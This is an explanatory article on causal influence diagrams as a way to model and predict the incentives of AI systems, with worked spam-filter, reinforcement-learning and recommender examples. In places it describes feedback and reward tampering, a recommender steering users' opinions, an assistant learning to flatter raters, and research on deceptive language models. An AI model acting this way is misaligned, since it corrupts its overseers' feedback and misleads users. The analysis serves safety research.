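# Causal influence diagrams for modelling the data flow of AI systems

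## What a causal influence diagram is and where it came from

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a system that makes a choice. It shows what the system chooses, what information is available when it chooses, which score the designers want the choice to raise, and which of these affect which others. Researchers at DeepMind, later joined by colleagues at Oxford, adapted it around 2019 from decision analysis, the discipline that helps people choose under uncertainty. They wanted to predict what trained AI systems have reason to do. Most early applications were in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards, but the definition also covers other systems, such as an email spam filter, which is an easier first example.

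Suppose the filter reads the text of a message and outputs one of two verdicts, "spam" or "genuine". During training it earns one point when the verdict matches the true type of the message, and nothing otherwise. The diagram has four nodes:

```
message type ---> text ....> [verdict] ---> {score}
      |                                        ^
      +----------------------------------------+
```

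Message type and text are chance nodes, variables that the world or some fixed process sets. The verdict, in square brackets, is a decision node, a variable whose value the filter chooses. The score, in braces, is a utility node, the variable that the filter is trained to increase. Printed diagrams usually show chance nodes as circles or rounded boxes, decisions as squares or rectangles, and utilities as diamonds. Some papers use the term "structure node" for chance node. The arrows never form a loop.

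The dotted arrow from the text to the verdict is an information link, which means that the text is available to the filter when it produces its verdict. The true type has no such link, so the filter can learn about it only through the text. The diagram doesn't specify the rule the filter uses to go from text to verdict, which is called the policy. A policy could be "flag every message that contains the word *prize*", a neural network with frozen weights, or a coin toss.

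A diagram of a filter already in use can still include a score, even though nobody awards the filter points any more. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, call the utility "a kind of fiction" for this reason. The system receives no reward after training, but it goes on behaving as if it were maximising the old one, so the old score still predicts what it does. This assumes the training worked well enough, and predictions from the diagram depend on that assumption.

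### What the arrows mean

A solid arrow stands for causal influence, which is tested by intervention, meaning that a variable is set from outside while the rest of the system's workings stay unchanged. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) defines the arrows so that an intervention on a node can affect its descendants, the nodes reached by following arrows from it, but never its ancestors. For example, adding the word "prize" to a friend's letter may change a spam filter's verdict, but it does not make the letter spam. The arrow therefore runs from the letter's type (spam or not) to its text, even though the filter infers the type from the text.

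Passive observation often cannot settle which way an arrow should point. Dawid (2024), in *What Is a Causal Graph?*, points out that A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C all imply the same thing about data, that A and C are independent given B. Dawid also warns against reading causal meaning into a graph that merely summarises correlations. An arrow gets its causal meaning from a rule stated separately from the drawing, which here is the rule about interventions.

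An arrow, such as the one from type to text, only allows for a direct effect, which may be tiny. Leaving an arrow out rules the direct effect out. Felix Elwert wrote in a 2013 introduction, quoted in *Causal Diagrams* (2018), that "present arrows represent the analyst's ignorance", whereas missing arrows are claims to knowledge. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues set a somewhat stricter rule, that a directed path should run from one node to another exactly when an outside change to the first could affect the second. A superfluous arrow breaks that rule too, but it only stops the modeller from ruling something out, while a wrongly missing arrow leads to false conclusions.

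The spam diagram contains several such claims. It has no arrow from verdict to text, which means that filtering does not change what people send. That is a safe assumption for a single message, but it is false over a year because spammers rewrite whatever gets blocked. The diagram also has no arrow from type to verdict, which means that the filter gets information about the true type only through the text. This claim is false if the training files have "junk" in their names and the filter can read them.

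Leaving out a node can also be a claim. Dawid cites a definition by Miguel Hernán and James Robins under which any common cause of two nodes in the graph must itself be in the graph, even if nobody can measure it. An effect is also "direct" only relative to the nodes in the graph. If a node for the spammer's template is added between type and text, the single arrow becomes a path of two arrows.

### When one variable carries information about another

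The text does not cause the type, yet it carries a good deal of information about it. The test for information is d-separation: a way to find out from the graph whether one variable can carry information about another, given what one already knows. One takes each path between the two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and checks every node in the middle of it. Each middle node fits one of these patterns:

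- Chain, as in message type → text → verdict. Information passes until one knows the middle node. To someone who has read the text, the verdict adds nothing about the type.
- Fork, as in text ← message type → score. Again, knowing the middle node closes the path. For a given verdict, the words help to predict the score, but not for someone who already knows the type.
- Collider, as in message type → score ← verdict. Here the path is closed until one learns the middle node or something downstream of it. Anyone who hears that the filter answered "spam" and scored a point can work out that the message was spam.

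Given a set Z of known variables, a path is open if no chain or fork node on it is in Z and every collider on it is in Z or has a descendant in Z. Z d-separates two variables when no path between them is open.

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues explain that d-separated variables are independent whatever probabilities are attached to the diagram. If two variables are not d-separated, some choice of probabilities makes them dependent, and a 1995 result by Christopher Meek implies that almost every choice does. The graph alone can therefore prove that one variable carries no information about another, but not that it carries some. The same limit applies to the graphical tests for which inputs can matter to a decision.

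Dawid describes an equivalent procedure, called moralisation, that some will find easier to do by hand. The first step is to delete every node that is neither part of the question nor an ancestor of one that is. The next is to join any two remaining nodes that share a child, and then drop the arrowheads. If every remaining route between two variables passes through a known variable, the two are separated. For example, to check whether the verdict carries information about the type given the text, one first deletes the score. This leaves type, text and verdict in a row, and the known text blocks the only route. If the score is also known, it is part of the question and has to stay. The procedure then joins its parents, type and verdict, so they are no longer separated.

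### The model behind the drawing

The drawing fixes only the structure. To compute anything one needs the quantities too, and Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, supply them in what they call a structural causal influence model. They write it M = ⟨G, ℰ, F, P⟩, where

- G is the diagram, with finitely many possible values for each variable and real numbers for the utilities;
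- ℰ contains one outside noise variable for each node, standing for whatever the diagram omits;
- F contains a function for every node except the decision, which computes the node's value from its parents and its noise;
- P is a probability distribution under which the noise variables are independent of one another.

Requiring the noise terms to be independent is another form of the common-cause rule. An omitted factor that affected two nodes would make their noise terms dependent, so it would need its own node.

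The decision has no function because the policy will supply it. A policy π takes the values of the nodes with information links into the decision, plus some noise if the policy is random, and returns a decision. Adding π gives every node a function. The result, M_π = ⟨ℰ, V, F ∪ {π}, P⟩, where V is the set of all nodes, is an ordinary structural causal model of the kind that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. An intervention do(X = x) replaces the function for X with the constant x and keeps all the others. An optimal policy maximises expected total utility.

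Suppose 40 per cent of messages are spam, and the text node records only whether the word "prize" occurs. Its noise is a random whole number from 1 to 10. A spam message contains the word if the number is 5 or less, and a genuine message contains it only if the number is 1. The filter has four deterministic policies. Always answering "genuine" scores 0.6 points on average, and always answering "spam" scores 0.4. Flagging only the messages with the word scores 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74, and flagging only those without it scores 0.26.

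With the best of these policies fixed, we can use the model to calculate separately what happens when "prize" is observed and when it is inserted. Among messages that contain the word, 0.20 / 0.26, or about 77 per cent, are spam. If someone inserts the word into every message, the share of spam stays at 40 per cent, but the filter flags everything and its average falls to 0.4.

Tables of probabilities would have been enough for all of that, and the 2019 definition uses them. Functions and noise become necessary for counterfactual questions, which are about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. *Causal Inference* (2025), an overview of the field, borrows an example from Jonas Peters and colleagues. Someone offers you $10,000 for predicting a coin flip, and you guess heads and lose. Guessing heads rather than tails has no effect on your expected winnings,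 but on this flip it cost you $10,000. Everitt, Carey and colleagues need counterfactuals because they ask whether a decision would have been different if some other variable had changed and all the noise had stayed the same.

Dawid objects that no data can reveal which functions are right. In the spam example, one could draw two separate random numbers instead of one, the first applying if the message is spam and the second if it is genuine. Every frequency and experimental result would stay the same. But the probability that a spam message containing "prize" would still have contained the word had it been genuine would change from 0.2 to 0.1. The objection seems right for senders and readers, but it has less force for components that engineers wrote themselves, since they can look up the function.

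### From advice to prediction

*A Review of Representation Issues and Modeling Challenges with Influence Diagrams* (Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy, 2011) traces the first influence diagrams to 1973. The Decision Analysis Group at Stanford Research Institute was modelling political conflicts in the Persian Gulf for the Defense Intelligence Agency, and was trying to put a value on the information the agency produced. A researcher named Miller invented the notation, and Ronald Howard came up with the name. *Influence Diagrams* (Howard and Matheson, 2005) presents the diagrams as descriptions that computers can process and laypeople can follow. *From the Guest Editor* (Horvitz, 2005) explains that this paper had been around since 1981 as a technical report that was hard to get hold of. In a typical problem, an oil prospector must decide whether to pay for a seismic test and then whether to drill. Arrows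 into chance nodes meant probabilistic dependence, which was not necessarily causal.

The causal part came from artificial intelligence. In the 1980s, Pearl and others developed Bayesian networks, which are graphs of chance nodes, with d-separation as the exact rule for reading independences from them. Pearl went on to develop structural causal models. In *Influence Diagrams--Historical and Personal Perspectives*, he later argued that influence diagrams had only a mild effect on automated reasoning because they began without that kind of formal basis. Decision analysts also had doubts about Pearl's interventions. In 1995, David Heckerman and Ross Shachter asked what it would mean to intervene on someone's sex, and proposed diagrams that need to be causal only downstream of a decision.

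Dawid brought the two lines together in 2002 with a "functional influence diagram", which Everitt, Carey and colleagues credit as the origin of their own model, although Dawid argued in the same paper that such functions force modellers to specify relationships they may know nothing about. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2003) is the journal version of work on a diagram for several decision-makers, each with their own decisions and utilities. The 2001 version already shows that assigning a rule to every decision turns the diagram into an ordinary Bayesian network.

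All this work was for people who had a decision to make or a game to solve. For instance, they looked for useless inputs so that they could find a good policy faster. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues used the same mathematics to ask instead which variables the best policy would use, and which would be worth influencing, given what a system can observe and what its score depends on. Their running example is a program that recommends calorie intake from a fitness tracker's step count, rather than a reinforcement learner. Everitt, Carey and colleagues, who apply the method to grade prediction and content recommendation, say that they "invert the perspective". The publication list of Causal Incentives, the research group behind much of this later work, continues to 2024 with papers on fairness, deception and games, and a Python library called PyCID.

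The statement "the best policy uses this input" is true as advice whether or not anyone follows it, but it correctly predicts a system's behaviour only if training gets close to the best policy. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues concede that perfect rationality is almost always an unrealistic assumption, but defend it as the limit that increasingly capable systems approach.

### Reinforcement learning and supervised learning in one form

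The smallest reinforcement-learning problem has one action and one reward:

```
state 1 ....> [action 1] ---> state 2 ---> {reward 2}
   |                             ^
   +-----------------------------+
```

The system observes state 1 and acts. State 1 and the action together influence state 2, which determines the reward. No arrow leads directly from the action to the reward, so the action affects the reward only through state 2. For longer problems, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues repeat the pattern, and when the system does not know the rules of its environment, they add information links from past rewards to later actions. These links are arrows out of utility nodes, which the 2019 definition allows and the 2021 definition does not, so published diagrams differ on this point.

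Supervised learning, which trains a system on inputs paired with correct answers, fits the same form because each prediction is a single decision with an observation before it and a score after it. In the spam filter, for example, the text corresponds to state 1 and the verdict to the action. Unlike action 1, which changes state 2, the verdict changes only the score, since the correct labels do not depend on the filter's answer. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues add that a system trained this way keeps acting as if its answers had no effect on the labels, even if they do after deployment.

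According to Everitt, Carey and colleagues, a diagram with a single decision can also model bandit problems, where a system picks one option and sees only the reward for that option. It can model reinforcement learning over many steps too, if the choice of the whole policy counts as the decision.

### How it differs from a data-flow chart

An engineer sketching the spam filter would probably draw a mail server, a tokeniser that splits the text into pieces, a classifier, an inbox and a junk folder, with arrows showing how data move between them. That sketch leaves out half of the causal diagram, namely the true message type and the training score. No component has the true type while the program runs, and the training score is not part of the running program. But these two nodes are the reason the filter should use the word "prize" when it classifies a message.

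The two kinds of diagram also differ in what one can conclude from them. Tom Everitt recalled in a forum discussion that he had looked into information-flow diagrams and been surprised at how hard it was to make them precise, and that they seemed to have no formal semantics. That is a fair description of the boxes and arrows in most design documents, though it is too strong as a general claim, since some data-flow programming languages have exact semantics. In a design document, a missing arrow between two boxes may mean that no data pass between them, or only that the person drawing had no room for it. In a causal influence diagram, a missing arrow has a definite meaning, so the graph is wrong if two variables turn out to be dependent given a third that d-separates them in the graph.

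Causal influence diagrams also cannot contain cycles. If a classifier writes to a store and later reads from it, a flow chart can show the two as boxes with arrows both ways. In a causal influence diagram, the modeller has to split the store into its contents before and after the write. A flow chart is still a sensible place to start, because it shows the components and most of the information links. The modeller then has to add the score and the parts of the world that no component stores.

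## Choosing the nodes: decisions, context, intentions and feedback

A flow chart shows a system's components but not which of them make choices. In the spam filter, the tokeniser and the classifier are both programs that turn one piece of data into another. Most modellers would still give the classifier's verdict a decision node and treat the tokeniser as a fixed step between the text and the classifier. They need a reason to treat the two differently, because a causal influence diagram supports predictions about best policies only for its decision nodes.

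### Decision or fixed machinery

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system whose policy would change if its actions came to have different effects. A firm that sets its price to make a profit is an agent in this sense, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost. A rock that blocks a pipe may reduce the flow as well as a valve could, but it is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

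Kenton and colleagues record such changes by giving every ordinary variable a mechanism node, which represents how the variable depends on its parents. The mechanism is the policy for a decision node, a physical law or a table of probabilities for a chance node, and the scoring rule for a utility node. In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares in a row and sets off left or right across ice. It reaches the side it intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left.

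```
   +-------------------------------------+
   v                                     |
 policy <-------- iciness        cheese placement
   |                 |                   |
   v                 v                   v
[direction] ---> position -------> {cheese won}
```

The upper row contains the mechanisms. Going right wins the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left wins it with probability 0.30. If someone starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, a mouse that has learned about the change will go left. It will also go left if the ice becomes so slippery that it usually slides the wrong way. The policy responds to both other mechanisms, so it has an arrow from each.

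The mouse needs a chance to notice the change. *Agency from a causal perspective*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, illustrates this with Mr Jones, who waters his lawn. If he gets a type of grass that needs less water, he can adapt his watering habits. A change to the grass on one particular day, after his habits have settled, comes too late to affect them. For the mouse, one would change the ice for many rounds, wait until the learning has settled, and compare its habits with those it had before the change.

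Kenton and colleagues also apply the test to a thermostat by supposing that the heater now cools the room. The thermostat still switches the heater on whenever the room is cold, which makes the room colder, so on its own it fails the test and counts as fixed machinery. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes. The switch setting can therefore be a decision node in a diagram that covers both design and use.

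The same is true of a trained classifier. Suppose the spam filter's scoring rule changes so that flagging a genuine message loses ten points. In the earlier example, 40 per cent of messages were spam, and "prize" occurred in half of the spam and a tenth of the genuine mail. Under the new rule, the average score for flagging messages with that word drops from 0.74 points to 0.14, and the best policy is to flag nothing, which averages 0.6. A filter retrained under this rule would stop flagging messages, but the installed filter would continue as before because its weights are frozen. Kenton and colleagues likewise count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the resulting policy.

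Whether a component is a decision therefore depends on whether the modeller counts training as part of the system. Training belongs in the system if the modeller wants to know what it will lead to. If the modeller only wants to know what a frozen classifier will do with a given input, the classifier can be a chance node whose function is a neural network. Language models are a mixed case because, as MacDermott and colleagues point out, people can teach them some things in the prompt. A chat model that reads in its instructions that false alarms are a serious problem will probably flag fewer messages, even though its weights are the same. For changes that a prompt can describe, the running model may pass the test without retraining.

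The same experiments help to locate the utility node. If someone makes the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, changes to the ice no longer affect the policy, so the mouse's position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. The arrow from cheese placement to policy does not depend on anything further downstream. Kenton and colleagues call such an arrow terminal. They put a utility node at the variable whose mechanism it leaves and a decision node at the variable whose mechanism it enters. A terminal arrow must also disappear when the decision loses all its effects, because any remaining change in the policy could not be due to the decision's consequences.

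A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one, because the change may have been too small. If spam rises from 40 to 60 per cent of messages, flagging those that contain "prize" is still the best policy, so even a retrained filter will behave the same. Flagging every message becomes better only when spam exceeds about 64 per cent. The proof that the method recovers the right diagram therefore assumes that experimenters can make a variable depend on its parents in any way they choose. It also assumes that the system always finds a best policy.

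The opposite danger is finding agents everywhere. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, note that any variable can be described as an agent with a constant score, since every policy is then equally good. Such a description is never wrong, but it is useless for prediction. They call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms.

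A modeller can spot a component wrongly drawn as a decision because it stays the same when the best policy changes. Drawing a decision as a fixed component is a mistake that can go unnoticed until the next retraining, when the component changes because something elsewhere in the graph did.

### What the system observes and what stays hidden

A variable with no information link to a decision is latent for that decision, even if the designers know its value. For a reinforcement-learning system in an environment with unknown rules, *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* draws the unknown parts of the rules as latent nodes. Past states and rewards carry information about these nodes. If the system cannot observe the current state, the diagram has separate observation nodes with links to the decisions, and the state itself has no links to them.

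The spam filter shows the effect of drawing a latent variable as observed. Suppose the diagram has an information link from the true message type to the verdict. The best policy is then to copy the type, which scores a full point every time. The type and the verdict together also d-separate the text from the score, so an engineer might conclude that the filter doesn't need the text. In fact the filter receives only the text, and can average at most 0.74. A system modelled with this mistake scores well below the best score possible in the diagram, and it reacts to inputs that are irrelevant according to the diagram. If the modeller has instead missed an input, the system may score higher than the diagram allows. A filter that averages 0.9 when the best policy on the drawn inputs gets 0.74 must have another source of information, such as the names of the files.

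Modellers can also confuse knowing how a variable usually behaves with knowing its value. Kenton and colleagues discuss a system whose actions a human can override. During training, the system may learn how the overrides work and its policy may adapt to them, which is represented by an arrow between mechanisms. This doesn't imply that the system can tell, when choosing an action, whether a human will override that action. An earlier diagram by Eric Langlois and Tom Everitt had an information link from the override scheme to the policy, which readers could take to mean that the system knows in advance whether an override will happen. The redrawn version has separate nodes for the action the system chooses and the action that takes place, and the system observes only the state.

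### The user's intention, the designer's objective and the system's own

What a user wants is another variable that is easy to draw as observed by mistake. Suppose someone asks a writing assistant to "make this shorter", hoping to fit a paragraph onto a slide, and then rates the answer:

```
intention ---> request ....> [answer] ---> {rating}
    |                                         ^
    +-----------------------------------------+
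```

The graph has the same shape as the spam filter's. The intention is a latent cause of the request, and it also affects the rating, since the user will judge the answer by whether it fits the slide. A direct link from the intention to the answer would make the request redundant, and the system would gain nothing by asking the user a clarifying question. So if a modeller follows the rule that every decision needs a link from intention and context, the intention link has to come from the request or some other record that the system can read.

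The utility node should contain the designer's objective only in the form that training rewards. The company behind the assistant may want satisfied users, but if it trains on ratings, the rating is the utility node and satisfaction is at most a chance node that influences it. If satisfaction were the utility node, the diagram would not show that the assistant might learn to flatter people into giving high ratings. The test for terminal arrows can help distinguish the two. If a retrained assistant would no longer adapt to what satisfies users once ratings stopped depending on satisfaction, then satisfaction was only a means to high ratings.

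Jørgensen and colleagues would prefer not to draw utilities as nodes. They imagine two agents, one who wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and one who wants as few as possible. If their utilities were nodes, no intervention could change one alone, because each score logically determines the other. They instead define a utility as a function of the variables in the graph. With a single system and a single score, the choice makes little practical difference.

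The system's own intention should not have a node either, because nobody knows how to set it from outside while leaving the rest of the system's workings unchanged. Kenton and colleagues advise using only variables that one knows how to measure and set. People can write a goal into the prompt, but then the node is the text of the prompt, which the system observes like any other input.

### Inferring an intention from behaviour

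*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention without such a node. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome by an action if some other action would have been at least as good for the agent, had it also been guaranteed to cause that outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the payout is worth 100 to him and the garage 60, so the fire leaves him 40 better off. If he were sure to get the payout without a fire, doing nothing would be worth 100, which is more than 40, so he intends to get the payout. If the car were sure to be destroyed without a fire, doing nothing would still be worth 0, which is less than 40, so destroying the car is a side effect he doesn't intend.

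The formal version compares the policy π that the agent follows with an alternative π̂. It looks for a set of variables Y, and for the circumstances W in which each of them counts, such that

E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U, with Y held in W at the values it would have under π],

where U is the total utility. The agent intends the outcomes of Y in those circumstances if no smaller choice of Y or W would satisfy the inequality. The definition uses sets because people often act for several reasons at once. Alice gives to charity to help others, to look good and to get a tax deduction, and no single one of these would have been enough. All three are intended, but the charity's newsletter, which she also starts receiving, is not. The restriction to particular circumstances rules out lucky accidents. A video recommender scores a point when the user watches, but if the user falls asleep with the app running, the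 recommender did not intend that particular point, since nothing it chose could have affected it.

We can rule out some intentions from the graph alone. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a directed path runs from its decision through the outcome's variable to a utility node. Alice's car is downstream of the fire but has no path to Bob's utility. When such a path exists, the outcome is intended under some choice of functions and probabilities, but not necessarily under the actual ones.

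The graph in this definition represents the world as the agent believes it to be. In an old example from philosophy, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis did not intend this death, because he believed the pedestrian and his uncle were two different people. An AI system's beliefs are hard to determine, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the definition, which tests whether the policy changes when the outcome is guaranteed to happen anyway. They prove that the two versions agree if the system finds a best policy after every intervention and only changes policy for a strict gain.

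They first apply the behavioural version to published experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin while avoiding obstacles. In the standard levels, the coin is always at the far right. When experimenters put the coin in front of a system trained on those levels, the system ignored it and ran to the end, so getting the coin was not, by itself, its reason for running right. A system trained with coins in many places changed course when the coin was in front of it, so by the same test it intended to get the coin.

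Their tests on language models are a handful of conversations with GPT-4:

- A user who fears a heart attack asks whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 says to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user adds that an ambulance is on its way, it recommends the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that it intended the user to get medical help.
- The instructions set GPT-4 the goal of making the user say "banana" once. It hints at a long yellow fruit. If the user has already said "banana", it drops the hints, but if the user says "apple", it carries on. So it intended "banana" and not "apple".
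- The instructions add that the user will say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 now steers towards "monkey" first, and moves on to "banana" once the user has said it. An outcome that serves only as a means also counts as intended.

The test gives a strange result in another conversation. A user asks GPT-4 to translate a French text containing instructions for making an explosive, and it does. When the user adds that they already know how to make the explosive, GPT-4 refuses. Applied mechanically, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make it. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was about, like Louis with the pedestrian, or that the new sentence may have changed how it balanced being helpful against avoiding harm. The added sentence both fixed the outcome and named the explosive. Testing a prompt that named the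 explosive without claiming that the user already knew how to make it would help to separate these two effects.

These demonstrations illustrate the method well but are weak evidence about GPT-4. Ward and colleagues count any change in the meaning of an answer as a change of policy, although they acknowledge that small differences in a prompt can affect what a model writes. A proper test would need many rewordings of each prompt, including some that should not change the answer.

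Evidence that a model has an intention can leave open where the intention came from. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reports experiments on models that deceive in pursuit of an objective supplied by the experimenters. Some of the results support a causal mechanism for deception, rather than only showing that the models gave deceptive answers. But apart from random sampling, training and input together determine what a model writes, so the same behaviour could also be explained by an objective that comes entirely from outside the model. According to the paper, no existing experiment settles whether it does. The origin of the objective is important for questions of responsibility, but it matters less for drawing a diagram, where the aim is to predict what the system will do.

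### Feedback and time

Most systems in use are part of a feedback loop, like the one between a spam filter and the spammers who rewrite whatever it blocks. The modeller keeps the graph free of cycles by drawing a separate copy of each variable for every round, with arrows that only run forward in time. The filter's verdict this week influences the spammers' text next week, which has an information link to next week's verdict. Two or three rounds are usually enough to show the pattern.

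Learning is a loop too, and unrolling it explains where the arrows between mechanisms come from. Kenton and colleagues start with a system that repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. In round 2, its policy depends on what it chose and received in round 1. Omitting the variables of round 1 and merging the two copies of each mechanism leaves an arrow from the mechanism of the reward to the policy. Such an arrow therefore summarises a history of trial and error. They allow cycles among mechanisms, as when two players each adapt to the other's policy, but not among ordinary variables.

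Feedback can affect a system by changing how it is trained or by becoming part of its input. Reward modelling is a clear example of training feedback. Instead of writing a reward function by hand, designers have people judge the system's behaviour and train a second model, the reward model, to predict their judgements. The feedback may consist of comparisons, demonstrations or numerical ratings. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* gives these equations, where S stands for states, A for actions, D for feedback data and R for rewards:

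- D_i = G(S_1, A_1, …, S_i, A_i; Θ^H): the feedback in round i depends on everything that has happened so far and on the people's preferences Θ^H, through some process G.
- R_i = M(S_i | D_1, …, D_{i−1}): the reward model M, trained on all earlier feedback, scores the current state.

The arrows that lead up to the first reward with any feedback behind it are as follows, with the parents on the left:

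```
state 1                               ....> [action 1]
state 1, action 1                     --->  state 2
state 1, action 1, human preferences  --->  feedback 1
state 2, feedback 1                   --->  {reward 2}
```

The preferences are latent and affect the reward only through the feedback. Action 1 can therefore affect reward 2 in two ways. It can bring about a state that the reward model scores highly, which is what the designers want, or it can change the feedback people give and so change the reward model. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) uses the term "feedback tampering" for influencing the users who train a reward model. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) works out when a system has an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward process and how designers can prevent this.

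The arrows for user feedback depend on where the feedback goes. Suppose a user clicks "thumbs down" on an answer from a chat assistant that has finished training. If the software adds the complaint to the conversation, the next answer can depend on it, so the diagram needs an information link from the complaint to that answer. If the company only stores the click for the next training run, the click affects later rewards and has no link to any answer in the current conversation. If the company does both, the diagram needs both arrows. Someone who draws only the information link will expect the assistant to correct itself within the conversation and will miss any incentive the next version might have to influence the clicks.

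A utility node can also depend on training feedback that the diagram does not show. Everitt and colleagues proposed in 2021 scoring a content recommender on clicks predicted from a model of the user's original opinions, so that it would gain nothing by changing those opinions. In their diagram, no path leads from the recommendation through the user's changed opinions to the score. Kenton and colleagues reply that the conclusion depends on where the click predictor comes from. If engineers fit it to past clicks, as is common, it reflects how past recommendations changed people. If people began to react differently, the predictor would change, and so would the recommender's policy. The recommender may then be steering opinions even though the diagram looks the same. Kenton and colleagues conclude that this kind of reading is reliable only if no mechanism behind a chance or utility node depends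 on another mechanism. That condition is hard to meet when a system's score comes from a learned model. Drawing the model's training data as nodes, as in the reward-modelling diagram, shows such a dependence.

A modeller can still use a utility node to predict what a frozen policy does, because training kept whatever raised the score, just as the thermostat's designers chose the wiring that kept rooms warm. But training selected the policy for the conditions at the time. If spam rises to 95 per cent after the filter's release, the best policy is to flag everything, which averages 0.95 points. The frozen filter still flags only the messages with "prize" and averages 0.52. So the modeller should work out the best policy using the probabilities that held in training, and then run that policy under current conditions.

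The prediction can also fail if several objectives would have earned the same score in training. In the standard levels of CoinRun, getting the coin always coincided with reaching the far right. A diagram with the coin in the utility node predicted the agent's behaviour correctly until researchers moved the coin. Modellers can address this by looking for variables that always tracked the score in training and treating each as a possible utility.

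Some modellers separate learning from acting more thoroughly. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes the system with two diagrams instead of one, which is meant to show more explicitly what the machine-learning component does.

### Merging, splitting and leaving out nodes

Two careful modellers can draw different graphs of the same system, because a single variable in one graph may be several in the other. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* treats this as a trade-off between detail and the big picture, and gives the reward function as an example. A physical computer calculates the reward, so the program that does it is part of the state of the world. The diagram shows that the system might raise its reward by altering this program only if the program has its own node, rather than being part of a single "state" node. A node is worth splitting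 when the system could observe or influence one part of it without the other.

Sometimes a diagram is too coarse to show the feature it was meant to explain. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) presents a diagram of an agent with a safety layer that makes it indifferent to changes in part of its reward function. The same diagram fits the agent without the safety layer equally well. If two systems behave differently but have the same graph, the difference may lie in the functions behind the arrows. When the diagram is meant to show that difference, the modeller should look for variables that would make it visible in the graph.

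Nodes can be split too finely. Kenton and colleagues require variables to be logically independent, so that no value of one rules out a value of another by definition. A diagram should not contain both "number of words in the answer" and "answer is under 100 words", because nobody can change the second while holding the first fixed.

The reward-modelling diagram has no node for the reward model because the feedback data determine it, so arrows can run straight from the data to the rewards. The diagram does need a node for the human preferences, even though nobody observes them, because they are a common cause of the feedback in different rounds and the graph could not otherwise account for the correlation between rounds. When earlier AI systems help people to give feedback, the modeller can treat those systems as part of the process that produces the data. Giving them separate decision nodes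 seemed to complicate the diagram without adding much insight.

Leaving out a node can change the type of its neighbours. Kenton and colleagues describe a graph with three variables: a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer made from it, and whether its readings are correct. Their method labels the blueprint a decision and the correctness a utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the blueprint is left out, and the utility if the correctness is left out. Each version is reasonable for the variables it includes. But if a diagram omits what a system is scored on, it can show a means as the goal, and its predictions will go wrong as soon as that means stops improving the score.

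The hardest cases involve several decisions. Actor-critic systems, which are common in reinforcement learning, have two components. The critic predicts the reward for each possible action, and the actor picks the action with the highest prediction. The actor's score is the critic's prediction Y. The critic's score is −(R − Y)², where R is the actual reward, so it does best when its predictions are accurate. In 2019 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano questioned the reliability of incentive analysis with influence diagrams, using an apparently reasonable diagram of such a system in which only the critic makes a decision. Neither the state of the world nor the reward lies on a path from that decision to the score, so the system appears to have no reason to influence either, although in practice it pursues high reward. Kenton and colleagues attribute the mistake to the omission of the actor's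 decision, because their test identifies the actor as a second agent. They also suggest a coarser diagram with a single decision, the action, which leads to the state and then to the reward.

Jørgensen and colleagues supply the missing argument for the coarser diagram. They consider a merged model legitimate if every relevant intervention on the detailed model has a counterpart in the merged one, and both models then give the same probabilities for the merged variables. They prove that the single-decision diagram meets this condition in the actor-critic case, with the reward as its utility. A companion result shows that if none of the parts adapts to changes in other mechanisms, and the merged model keeps every distinction among the inputs, the merged node cannot be a non-trivial agent, so merging fixed mechanisms in this way does not produce a decision.

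Merging several decision-makers into one node can also work approximately. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their countries should pollute. They then modelled each country as a single decision-maker to predict how pollution would change when citizens' preferences changed. Compared with assuming no change, this simpler model reduced the prediction error by 95 per cent under a voting scheme that charges people for the effect of their votes on others, and by 89 per cent when the median vote decided. It increased the error by 9 per cent when a randomly chosen citizen decided. The simulation was deliberately simple, but it suggests that whether one decision node can stand for many depends largely on how individual choices combine.

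A shared utility is not enough to justify merging decisions into one node. Kenton and colleagues apply their method to a robot that helps a human, where both have the same utility but only the human knows what the human prefers. The method wrongly assigns all the decisions to one agent. Drawing those decisions as a single node would be worse, because a merged node inherits the information links of every decision in it. The human's preferences would become an observed input to that node, and the diagram would no longer show that the robot has to infer them from what the human does.

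## Drawing a system built from language-model calls

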